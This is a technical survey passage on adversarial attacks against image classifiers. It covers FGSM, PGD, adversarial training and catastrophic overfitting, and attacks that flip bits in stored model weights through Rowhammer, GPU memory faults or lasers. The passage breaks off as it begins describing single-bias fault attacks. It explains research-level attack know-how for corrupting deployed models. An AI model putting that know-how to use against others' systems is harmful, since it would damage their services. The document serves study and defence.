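# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and Its Use Against Model Weights: Input and Parameter Perturbation Compared

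## Gradients, stored weights and memory faults

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes a machine-learning model's input very slightly to cause the model to make a mistake. It moves every input value, such as each pixel of a photograph, by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the model's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a quick way to produce such altered inputs, which researchers call adversarial examples.

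An attacker might also change the model's weights, the values that training produced and that sit in a computer's memory whenever the model runs. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) applied much the same rule to the weights. A change to stored weights is called a parameter perturbation, while a change to the data given to a model is an input perturbation. The mathematics of the two is nearly identical, but they differ in what the attacker needs. Editing an image takes ordinary software, while altering the weights of somebody else's running model takes either control of the machine or a fault in its hardware.

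### Loss and gradient

A classifier is a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, such as pixel values. The parameters θ are the weights, which multiply values inside the network, and the biases, which the network adds to the results. The output is a score for each possible class. A loss L(f(x; θ), y) measures how far the output is from a target y, usually the correct label. (Goodfellow and colleagues write this loss as J(θ, x, y).) Training adjusts θ to reduce L while holding the examples fixed. An attacker tries to increase L by adjusting x or θ.

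The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each number changes. There is one for the input, ∂L/∂x, and one for the parameters, ∂L/∂θ, and a toy model with two inputs and two weights is enough to show how they are related. Let x = (1, 2) and let the weights be w = (0.5, −0.25). The model computes the weighted sum s = 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0, and the logistic function turns that into a probability of 0.5 for the correct class. The loss, minus the logarithm of that probability, is 0.693. At this point the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit by which s rises, so ∂L/∂s = −0.5. Each input affects s at a rate equal to its weight, and each weight affects s at a rate equal to its input. Hence

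- ∂L/∂x = −0.5 × w = (−0.25, 0.125)
- ∂L/∂w = −0.5 × x = (−0.5, −1)

The signs of the gradients give the direction in which to change each input or weight. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 lowers the first input and raises the second, and the loss rises to 0.731. If the attacker can instead change each weight by 0.1, lowering both weights raises the loss to 0.854. Both calculations share the factor −0.5.

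The gradients for the input and the weights also share computation in a network of many layers. A forward pass computes each layer's weighted sums in order, then the loss L. Backpropagation works from the loss back to the first layer, using the chain rule to find the rate at which L changes with each layer's weighted sums. Bu (2022), in *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation*, calls these rates the output gradients. Multiplying a layer's output gradient by the values that entered the layer gives the gradient for its weights. Multiplying the first layer's output gradient by that layer's weights gives the gradient for the input. Both calculations therefore use the same forward pass and output gradients.

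Bu also calculates that the forward pass, the output gradients and the parameter gradients each take about the same amount of arithmetic, so an attacker who wants only ∂L/∂x can skip a third of the work. In Bu's tests across six software libraries, a 50-step attack on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, ran 1.36 to 1.48 times faster without computing the parameter gradients. An attacker who targets weights still has to compute them.

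Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, instead computed the input and weight gradients in a single backward pass. They used this to speed up adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed examples so that it withstands them and normally needs several extra passes at every step to make the examples. By reusing the pass that updates the weights, and replaying each batch of images eight times, they trained a robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, in 785 minutes. Standard adversarial training took 5,418 minutes and ordinary training 780. Under a 20-step attack, their model classified 46.8% of images correctly, against 45.8% for the model from standard adversarial training.

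### The size of a change

An attack on an input is of interest only if the change is small, since anybody can fool a classifier by swapping one picture for another. A norm is a rule for putting a size on a list of changes. For the vector (3, −4, 0):

- the L1 norm adds up the absolute values: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7
- the L2 norm is the ordinary length: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5
- the max norm is the largest absolute value: 4

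FGSM limits the max norm of the change to a bound, epsilon (ε). No single value may move further than ε, but every value may move that far at once, so the total change to an image can be large. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If each moves by 8/255 of its full range, a common limit in experiments, the max norm of the change is about 0.03, while its L2 norm is about 12 and its L1 norm about 4,700.

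The L1 norm also appears as a property of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues note that when a model takes a weighted sum of its inputs, changing each input by up to ε can change the sum by at most ε times the L1 norm of the weights. In the toy model, the weights (0.5, −0.25) have an L1 norm of 0.75, and moving both inputs by 0.1 shifted s by 0.075, which is 0.1 times that norm.

One could measure changes to weights with the same norms. But a hardware fault acts on the bits that store a weight, and altering a single bit may change the weight by a negligible or an enormous amount.

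### How a computer stores a weight

Models have commonly kept their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the fraction. The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

where the digits after the point are binary. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, use 0.15625 as an example. It equals 1.25 × 2⁻³. The sign bit is 0. The exponent field must hold −3 + 127 = 124, which is 01111100 in binary. The fraction is a quarter, or .01 in binary, padded with zeros. The stored pattern is therefore

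0 01111100 01000000000000000000000

Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by about 0.000000015. Flipping the first bit of the exponent changes the weight to 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, a number with 38 digits. A single weight of that size can wreck a model's output.

Many deployed models use quantised weights instead, which take less memory and allow faster arithmetic. Each weight is stored as a short integer, often of 8 bits, and all the weights in a layer share one step size that converts the integers back to ordinary values. In the scheme that Rakin and colleagues use, the step size is the layer's largest weight divided by 127. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step size is 0.01. The weight 0.15625 is then 15.625 steps, which rounds to 16, so the model treats it as 0.16.

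Computers store such integers in two's complement, where the leading bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Sixteen is 00010000. If the leading bit flips, it becomes 10010000, which is −128 + 16 = −112, and the weight changes from 0.16 to −1.12. That is a large error for this layer, but no single flip can cause a larger one. Eight-bit integers range only from −128 to 127, so quantisation limits the error in any one weight, while floating-point storage has no such limit.

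The natural measure for changes of this kind is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two bit strings differ. The strings 00010000 and 10010001 differ in the first and last positions, so their Hamming distance is 2. The measure ignores how much each bit changes the weight. Flipping only the first bit of 00010000 changes the weight by 1.28 and flipping only the last changes it by 0.01, but the Hamming distance is 1 in both cases. It is closer to a measure of the attacker's effort than of the size of the change, which the norms above measure, so Rakin and colleagues use it as their limit.

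### Faults in hardware

A fault attack makes hardware store or compute a wrong value. Such attacks were in use before they were applied to neural networks. *DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018) describes attackers using faults to recover secret keys from encryption chips and to bypass smartcard PIN checks. It ranks the usual techniques by precision. Disturbing a chip's voltage or clock signal is the most basic, electromagnetic interference can target a location more closely, and laser injection is the most precise and can flip single bits. A laser attack needs physical access to the chip, so it is mostly limited to devices that an attacker can hold.

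Rowhammer needs no such access. It is a weakness of DRAM, the chips used as a computer's main memory. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a cell. The cells are laid out in rows, and very heavy access to some rows can disturb the charge in nearby rows until bits there flip. *RowHammer* (2016) summarises tests of 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014. Bits flipped in 110 of them, including every module from 2012 and 2013. This is a security problem because operating systems rely on keeping different programs' memory separate, and Rowhammer allows a program that accesses only its own data to alter another program's. Hong and colleagues therefore consider an attacker who rents a cloud virtual machine that shares a physical computer with the victim's model.

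*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses Rowhammer to cause faults in weights stored in DRAM and lasers for weights stored in SRAM, a faster kind of memory that usually sits on the processor.

Neither the attacker nor the owner can be sure that a given bit will flip. Engineers measure a chip's susceptibility by the smallest number of row activations that causes a first flip. According to *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* (2026), this number depends on factors including the module, the access pattern and the data stored in the rows involved. It also varies between rows and changes over time. Attack algorithms that assume a free choice of bits therefore overestimate how much control an attacker has over real hardware.

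Research on Rowhammer began with main memory, but large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs and cut model accuracy by up to 80%. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair small errors, prevented the attack. In August 2026, OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, passed on a warning about a successor named GPUThor, which flips several bits at once, more than the correction can handle. GPUThor crashed protected GPUs and gave the researchers who developed it full control of the host system. NVIDIA still recommends using error correction and isolating the GPU from the host's memory.

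### Threat models

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge and constraints, and what the attacker can change. Results about attacks mean little without one, because a method that ruins a model with a few changes is alarming only if someone could be in a position to make them.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes three attacker goals: denying others the use of a system (an availability breakdown), making it produce outputs that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), and extracting private information from it (a privacy compromise). A parameter perturbation that reduces a classifier to guessing is an availability breakdown, and an edited photograph that gets one face past a recognition system is an integrity violation.

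NIST sorts attackers' knowledge into levels:

- White-box: full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the settings used in training.
- Black-box: little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to submit queries and see the answers.
- Grey-box: anything between, such as knowing the architecture without the weights, or the weights without the training data.

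An attacker's knowledge matters here chiefly because backpropagation needs the weights. An attacker without them has to estimate the gradient from many queries, or compute it on a substitute model and hope that the result carries over to the target. Researchers use the terms more loosely than these definitions allow. In Rakin and colleagues' experiments, the attacker has the weights and a sample of 128 or 256 test images, but neither the rest of the data nor the correct labels. Many researchers would call this attack white-box, although it is grey-box by NIST's wording.

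An attacker's access to a model is separate from their knowledge of it. Hong and colleagues describe a "surgical" attacker, who can flip a bit at a chosen place in the model, and a "blind" one, who cannot tell where a flip will land. Full knowledge of the weights lets the surgical attacker choose how much damage to do but gives the blind attacker no significant advantage. NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes control of the test data and control of the model's parameters, but its examples of parameter control are planted Trojans and malicious training updates. NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, so a memory fault that changes a weight belongs partly to NIST's list and partly to those taxonomies.

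The budget is the limit on the change, which is ε for an input and a number of bits for stored weights. It can also include limits on queries, time and money.

### The two attack problems

Once a budget is set, each attack becomes an optimisation problem. Here δ is the change to the input, θ′ denotes the altered parameters, and B and B′ are the bit strings that store θ and θ′.

- **Input perturbation:** maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.
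- **Parameter perturbation:** maximise L(f(x; θ′), y) over θ′, subject to D(B, B′) ≤ N.

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the max norm, D is the Hamming distance and N is the number of bits the attacker may flip. Rakin and colleagues write the second problem with the loss of the unaltered model subtracted, which does not change the solution. They use the unaltered model's outputs for y, so their attacker does not need labels.

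An attacker must compute a new input perturbation for each image. A weight perturbation is computed using a sample of images, and the altered model then processes all users' inputs until someone restores the weights. In an input attack, each pixel can change by any amount up to ε, and FGSM changes them all. In a weight attack, each bit has only one other value, so the attacker must choose which few of the model's millions of bits to flip.

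## The fast gradient sign method on image classifiers

In 2013, Szegedy and a different group of co-authors found that neural networks misclassify photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. They found these adversarial examples with a slow numerical search. A year later, FGSM replaced the search with a single step, which made it practical to attack whole datasets and to train networks on the results.

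### The search that came first

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate the 2013 method as a search for the nearest misclassified image. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the attacker wants an image x′ that the classifier labels l, with every pixel between 0 and 1 and the squared L2 distance from x as small as possible. That problem can be very hard to solve directly, so Szegedy's group minimised a sum instead:

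c · ‖x − x′‖₂² + L(f(x′; θ), l)

The first term keeps x′ close to the original and the second pulls it towards the wrong label. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the attacker has to try different values to find the one that gives the closest adversarial image. Each value needs its own run of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that computes the gradient many times. The attacker has to repeat this whole search for each new image.

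Goodfellow and colleagues list other findings from that work. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including networks with a different architecture or different training data. Softmax regression, a classifier with only one layer of weights, was also vulnerable. Training on the altered images improved networks somewhat, but the search for them was too slow for this to be practical. Earlier explanations mostly blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the networks were too linear, and they derived FGSM by treating a network as if it were linear.

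### Deriving the sign rule

The attacker wants the change δ that raises the loss most, with no single value moving by more than ε. Close to x, a smooth loss is nearly equal to its linear approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the gradient ∂L/∂x. The attacker cannot change L(x), so only the sum matters. The max norm limits each δᵢ separately, which means that the attacker can maximise each term without regard to the others. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. Written for all the values at once, the solution is

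δ = ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. The whole computation takes one forward and one backward pass.

The rule doesn't depend on the sizes of the gradient's entries. A pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly, because moving an additional pixel by the same amount doesn't increase the max norm. Under a limit on the L2 norm, the best change would be proportional to the gradient, so most of it would go to the sensitive pixels.

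For logistic regression, the rule gives the true maximum. Let the score be s = w·x + b, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the loss be log(1 + exp(−ys)). The image affects the loss only through s, and the loss always rises as ys falls. The most damaging change is therefore whichever one lowers ys the most, and since s is linear in x, the sign rule finds it without any approximation. The loss after the attack is

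log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − ys))

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the fast gradient sign method on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the images altered with ε = 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

The L1 norm in that formula resembles the penalty in LASSO, a technique that adds the L1 norm of the weights to the training loss to keep weights small and set unneeded ones to zero. Zuo (2018) proves in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization* that training a one-layer model on FGSM examples has similar statistical properties, with an extra bias for some distributions of the data. But LASSO adds its penalty outside the loss, where it always applies, while adversarial training puts the penalty inside the logarithm, so it fades once the model classifies an example with a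 wide enough margin. This difference seems to matter in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues trained deeper networks successfully on FGSM examples with ε at 0.25, but an L1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck above 5% error on its training data.

In a deep network, the gradient changes as x moves. A sign that is correct at the original image may become wrong partway through the step, so FGSM is only an approximation for such networks, and how well it works has to be tested by experiment.

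### Many small changes

A model with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image, shows how changes too small to matter individually can add up. Suppose that a logistic regression model has 784 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05, and gives some image a score of 2. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.88 for the correct class. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. (The example ignores the limits of the pixel scale.)

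FGSM moves every pixel against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so all 784 lower it by 3.92, from 2 to −1.92. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.88 to 0.13.

Now suppose each pixel moves by 0.1 in a random direction. Each move still changes the score by 0.005, but about half raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. To change the model's answer, the noise would have to lower the score by 2, more than 14 standard deviations.

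Both changes have the same max norm, and to a person they would look about equally noisy. The effect of FGSM grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the effect of random noise grows with the square root of that number. The ratio between the two effects is 28 in this example, and it would be about 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, under the same assumption of equal-sized weights.

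### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several kinds of network, including maxout networks and radial basis function (RBF) networks. Maxout networks, which were among the best classifiers of the time, use units that output the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF network responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The test data included MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

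| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Mean confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Values of ε are not comparable across datasets because the pixel scales differ. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the full range and plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily because they are almost pure black and white. Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5. The best-known demonstration used a much smaller change, with ε at 0.007, about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. FGSM changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, gave to a picture, although the picture looked the same to a person.

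The RBF network misclassified more than half of the adversarial images, but it assigned almost no confidence to its wrong answers, so a user could have discarded them. It also generalised poorly to ordinary images. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper RBF networks, the ones that resisted attack had high error even on their training data.

They also tested two popular ideas about defence. One was that averaging many networks would cancel out their individual quirks. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted a single member. The other was that a network that had learned to model the images as well as their labels would recognise an altered image as unnatural. The one they tried had an error rate of 97.5%.

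### Training on the altered images

Since FGSM is so cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could produce new adversarial examples at every step of training. They trained on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its FGSM version:

½ L(f(x; θ), y) + ½ L(f(x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x); θ), y)

The examples change as the weights change, so the network always trains against attacks on its current weights. The maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence on the examples it misclassified was still 81.4%. Accuracy on clean digits also improved slightly, with the error rate of a larger version of the network falling from 1.14% to 0.78%.

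They also trained two control networks to test whether any noise of the same size would have worked as well. They trained one on images with each pixel randomly shifted up or down by ε, and the other on images with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε. The networks' error rates on FGSM examples were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no defence. The calculation with 784 pixels suggests that this is because random noise almost never points in the direction that causes errors, so a network can train on many noisy images without encountering a hard one.

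The 17.9% error rate was measured only against FGSM, so the experiment left open whether the network had become robust or had only learned to withstand this one-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues noted a related limitation, that training cannot account for how the attack will change when the weights change, because the derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined.

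### Is linearity the cause?

Many units in modern networks are nearly linear by design. A ReLU, for instance, outputs zero for a negative sum and passes a positive sum through unchanged. This near-linearity makes networks easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it also makes them easy to attack, because small changes to many inputs add up through the layers much as they do in logistic regression.

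"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives evidence beyond the success of FGSM that adversarial examples arise from linearity. As a digit image moved gradually along the FGSM direction, the scores for the ten classes changed piecewise linearly, and wrong answers filled wide, unbroken ranges of ε. Extreme nonlinearity would be expected to produce adversarial examples in small, scattered pockets instead. Linearity could also explain why the same image fools different networks, since networks that train on the same task would learn similar weights. Among images that both a maxout network and a softmax classifier got wrong, the softmax classifier, which is linear apart from its last step, chose the maxout network's wrong class 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for an RBF network, which is highly nonlinear, was 54.3%.

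Theorists later proved a version of the claim. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider a network with random weights, a single output whose sign gives the class, and d inputs, scaled so that the input vector has length √d. Their argument rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

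- The output is at most of order 1.
- The gradient with respect to the input has a length of order 1.
- The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d.

A step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to flip the output's sign. The step is about 1/√d times the length of the input, or around 1/28 when d = 784, ignoring the constants in the theorem. Because it follows the gradient rather than the gradient's sign, it is the L2 counterpart of FGSM.

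This proof applies only if the network's width stays below a limit that grows almost exponentially with d. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the limit and extend the result to many more types of unit and to deeper networks. Their proof also requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the image.

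However, these proofs apply to networks with random weights, as they are before training. They show that networks start out vulnerable to a single step, but not that training fails to remove this vulnerability. Montanari and Wu cite one result about trained two-layer networks, but it covers training sets of at most about √d examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. For images with 784 pixels, that is about 28 examples.

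The linear explanation is also incomplete. It describes how small changes add up when the weights respond to them, but not why training produces such weights. Larger images alone are not enough to make a classifier more vulnerable, because the evidence for the correct class can also add up over more pixels.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that adversarial examples arise from non-robust features, which are patterns in images that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. People do not notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy does not stop it from using them.

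In their main experiment, they chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image and perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unperturbed, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the target classes at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule under which the visible content of each picture consistently indicated the wrong class. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original data got 95.3%. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful from them.

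Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples work this way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) find that many do not. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether each adversarial image also changed the copies' answers. If it did, the attack had probably altered a feature that all the copies had learned from the data. If not, the attack had exploited a blind spot specific to the original network's weights, which they call an adversarial bug. Weak attacks on standard networks mostly exploited bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used features.

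They also repeated a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had built a dataset containing only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on this dataset gives a fairly robust network. In the repeat, a network trained this way classified only 2.0% of images correctly under attack at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the supposedly robust dataset still contains non-robust features. Whether or not that explanation is right, filtering the data has not so far been a substitute for adversarial training.

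Montanari and Wu point out that non-robust features and linearity are compatible. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) analyses a purely linear classifier whose inputs come in blocks that differ in how well they predict the label and how easily an attacker can disturb them. The model reproduces the main behaviour seen in experiments, including a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, although in some directions the classifier can gain protection without losing accuracy. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly gives linearity and features separate roles. Linearity lets an attacker use gradients, but which directions are sensitive depends on how the network packs many features into a limited number of dimensions, so the same feature could be robust in one arrangement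 and brittle in another.

Other competing explanations are geometric. In 2016 Tanay and Griffin attributed adversarial examples to the boundary between classes, which can separate the data well and still be tilted so that it lies very close to the images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the regions on either side of the boundary. For each class, they started from random noise and followed the gradient to sample images that a network assigns to that class with over 90% confidence. In CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, these samples varied in about 3,060 independent directions, while natural pictures of a class vary in about 20. If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is probably close to some part of it.

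Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had class regions of lower dimension. That is a correlation, and adversarial training might well produce both the robustness and the lower dimension. They derive a causal link only for a simplified model in which the regions are ellipsoids. The figure of 3,060 also depends on the measure. A second method gives only a lower bound of about 500, which is still far above 20.

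Of these accounts, the linear one best explains why a single step succeeds. The non-robust features account has the strongest evidence for why networks have exploitable directions, at least for attacks of ordinary strength. The geometric account may describe the same facts in different terms. None of this means that the loss is exactly linear. If it were, a single step would be the best possible attack, and more steps would not improve it.

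### What a single step misses

More steps do gain something. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a small FGSM step, with step size α, and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∂L/∂x at xₜ))

The clip operation keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and within the valid pixel range. The attack often starts from a random point inside those limits.

A one-pixel example shows how FGSM can fail where PGD succeeds. Suppose that moving the pixel by δ changes the loss by 8δ − 100δ², and that ε is 0.1. At δ = 0 the slope is 8, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full 0.1. This is the right direction, but the step overshoots the peak at δ = 0.04. The loss changes by 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the attack slightly improves the model's answer. PGD with steps of 0.02 moves to 0.02 and then to 0.04, where the slope is zero, and stops there with the loss 0.16 higher than at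 the start.

A network whose loss curves like this will look robust to anyone who tests it with FGSM. Madry and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks trained on FGSM examples do in fact remain vulnerable to attacks with several steps, as Bubeck and colleagues recount, and that training on PGD examples gives better protection. PGD training has been the standard method since then. In formal terms it looks for weights that minimise the worst loss an attacker can cause:

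minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, though much better than FGSM does. It also takes a lot of computation. The free training of Shafahi and colleagues was one attempt to reduce that computation, and another was to go back to a single step and try to make it work.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training often goes well for a while and then fails suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which accuracy under PGD drops to around zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Someone who monitors only accuracy on the FGSM training examples would see an improvement and miss the failure.

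Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the failure in detail. Pan trained ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM examples at ε = 8/255. In one epoch, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves:

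- accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%
- accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%
- the cosine between the direction of the training attack and the direction of a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00

The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. After the collapse, the single step no longer pointed close to the direction that would do damage. The network was in effect training on clean images, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy. Checking more often, Pan found that the cosine starts to decline 200 to 300 batches before robustness does, which is too short a gap to show up in tests made once per epoch.

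A weak attack can also miss the problem. The collapsed network's accuracy rose to 86% against three small PGD steps. This is gradient masking, in which the loss is so flat or curved near the image that the local gradient is a poor guide to the adversarial examples that still exist within the allowed range.

Pan compared the collapsed weights with an exponential moving average, a running mean of the weights over recent batches, which had stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. Because the loss hardly changes along this line, training does almost nothing to move the weights back and correct the collapse. (Pan recalibrated the network's normalisation statistics before every test, and reports that the effect disappears without this step.)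 Without any attacker, a modest change in the weights thus removed nearly all of the network's robustness while its ordinary accuracy improved.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response from a model. On this view, the FGSM perturbation becomes a trigger for the network, which would fit the rise in accuracy under FGSM. This is compatible with Pan's account, which concerns where training moves the weights rather than what they compute.

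Most of the proposed remedies change the attack. According to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), single-step training is weak because one step often fails to find an effective attack. In 2020 Wong and colleagues added a random change to the image before taking the step, so that the network could not adapt to one predictable point. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and drops the clipping. GradAlign instead adds a penalty when the gradients at neighbouring points differ, which discourages the curvature that makes a single step fail. Other methods adjust the step size during training or start from perturbations saved in earlier epochs.

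Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their moving average if accuracy under PGD, measured on a set of held-out images at the end of each epoch, has dropped by more than a threshold. The reset is not enough for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combines it with a training loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training with this loss collapsed in half of the runs without the reset and in none with it.

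### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Researchers usually measure it with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks that needs no tuning. The result is only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where AutoAttack fails. Older figures obtained with FGSM, including the 17.9% error rate from 2014, are not comparable with AutoAttack results and are now mainly of historical interest.

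Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained over twenty methods under the same conditions, with the same network for each dataset and no extra data. These are some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Training method | Steps per attack | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | one | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 |
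| FGSM with a random start | one | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | one | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | one | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| LIET | one | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | one | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 |
| PGD | several | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | several | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |

LIET withholds information about the labels during training, and NuAT penalises inconsistent outputs for similar images. Both come within about half a percentage point of the best PGD result in less than half the time. Pan and Yao write that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The single-step methods clearly surpass PGD only when it is trained without weight averaging. Since the other methods used weight averaging, the last row, where PGD uses it too, is the fairer comparison. Pan's method with the reset scores 50.45%, which is also level with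 that row. Pan helped develop both LIET and the benchmark, although the benchmark's code is public.

The table makes single-step training look more dependable than it is. For every run, Pan and Yao kept the version of the network that did best under PGD on held-out images, so the 37.3% for plain FGSM comes from a network saved before any collapse. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation over three runs of 5.3 points for the random-start method and 25 for ELLE, another single-step method. A method that does well on one dataset may also do poorly on another. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, NuAT reached only 14.4%, while LIET reached 26.6% and PGD with weight averaging 26.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which is harder still, the best methods scored just below 20%.

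A mid-sized network with the best available training still misclassifies about half of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker can change each pixel by 3% of its range, and that training lowers its accuracy on unaltered images by more than ten points. Larger networks do better. The leading entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their AutoAttack scores, use bigger architectures and hundreds of millions of synthetic training images. Pan and Yao object that these entries' scores can't be used to tell whether the training method improved or only the resources increased, and that with so much synthetic data, some of it may closely resemble the test images. Salvatore and colleagues, who used networks of widely varying robustness, judge that even after a decade of work, neural networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision.

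## Flipping one bit of a floating-point weight

Adversarial training prepares a network for altered images, on the assumption that the weights do not change after training. An attacker who can change the weights does not need to alter any images, because a damaged network misclassifies ordinary ones. Some of these attacks do not need a gradient, since raising a single bias or flipping one bit of a floating-point weight can be enough.

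### The first attacks on stored parameters

In *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (2017), Liu, Wei and colleagues proposed the earliest attacks on stored parameters: a single bias attack, which changes one number, and a gradient descent attack, which changes many weights slightly to avoid detection.

The single bias attack is easiest to follow in a network's last layer, where the score for class k is

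zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

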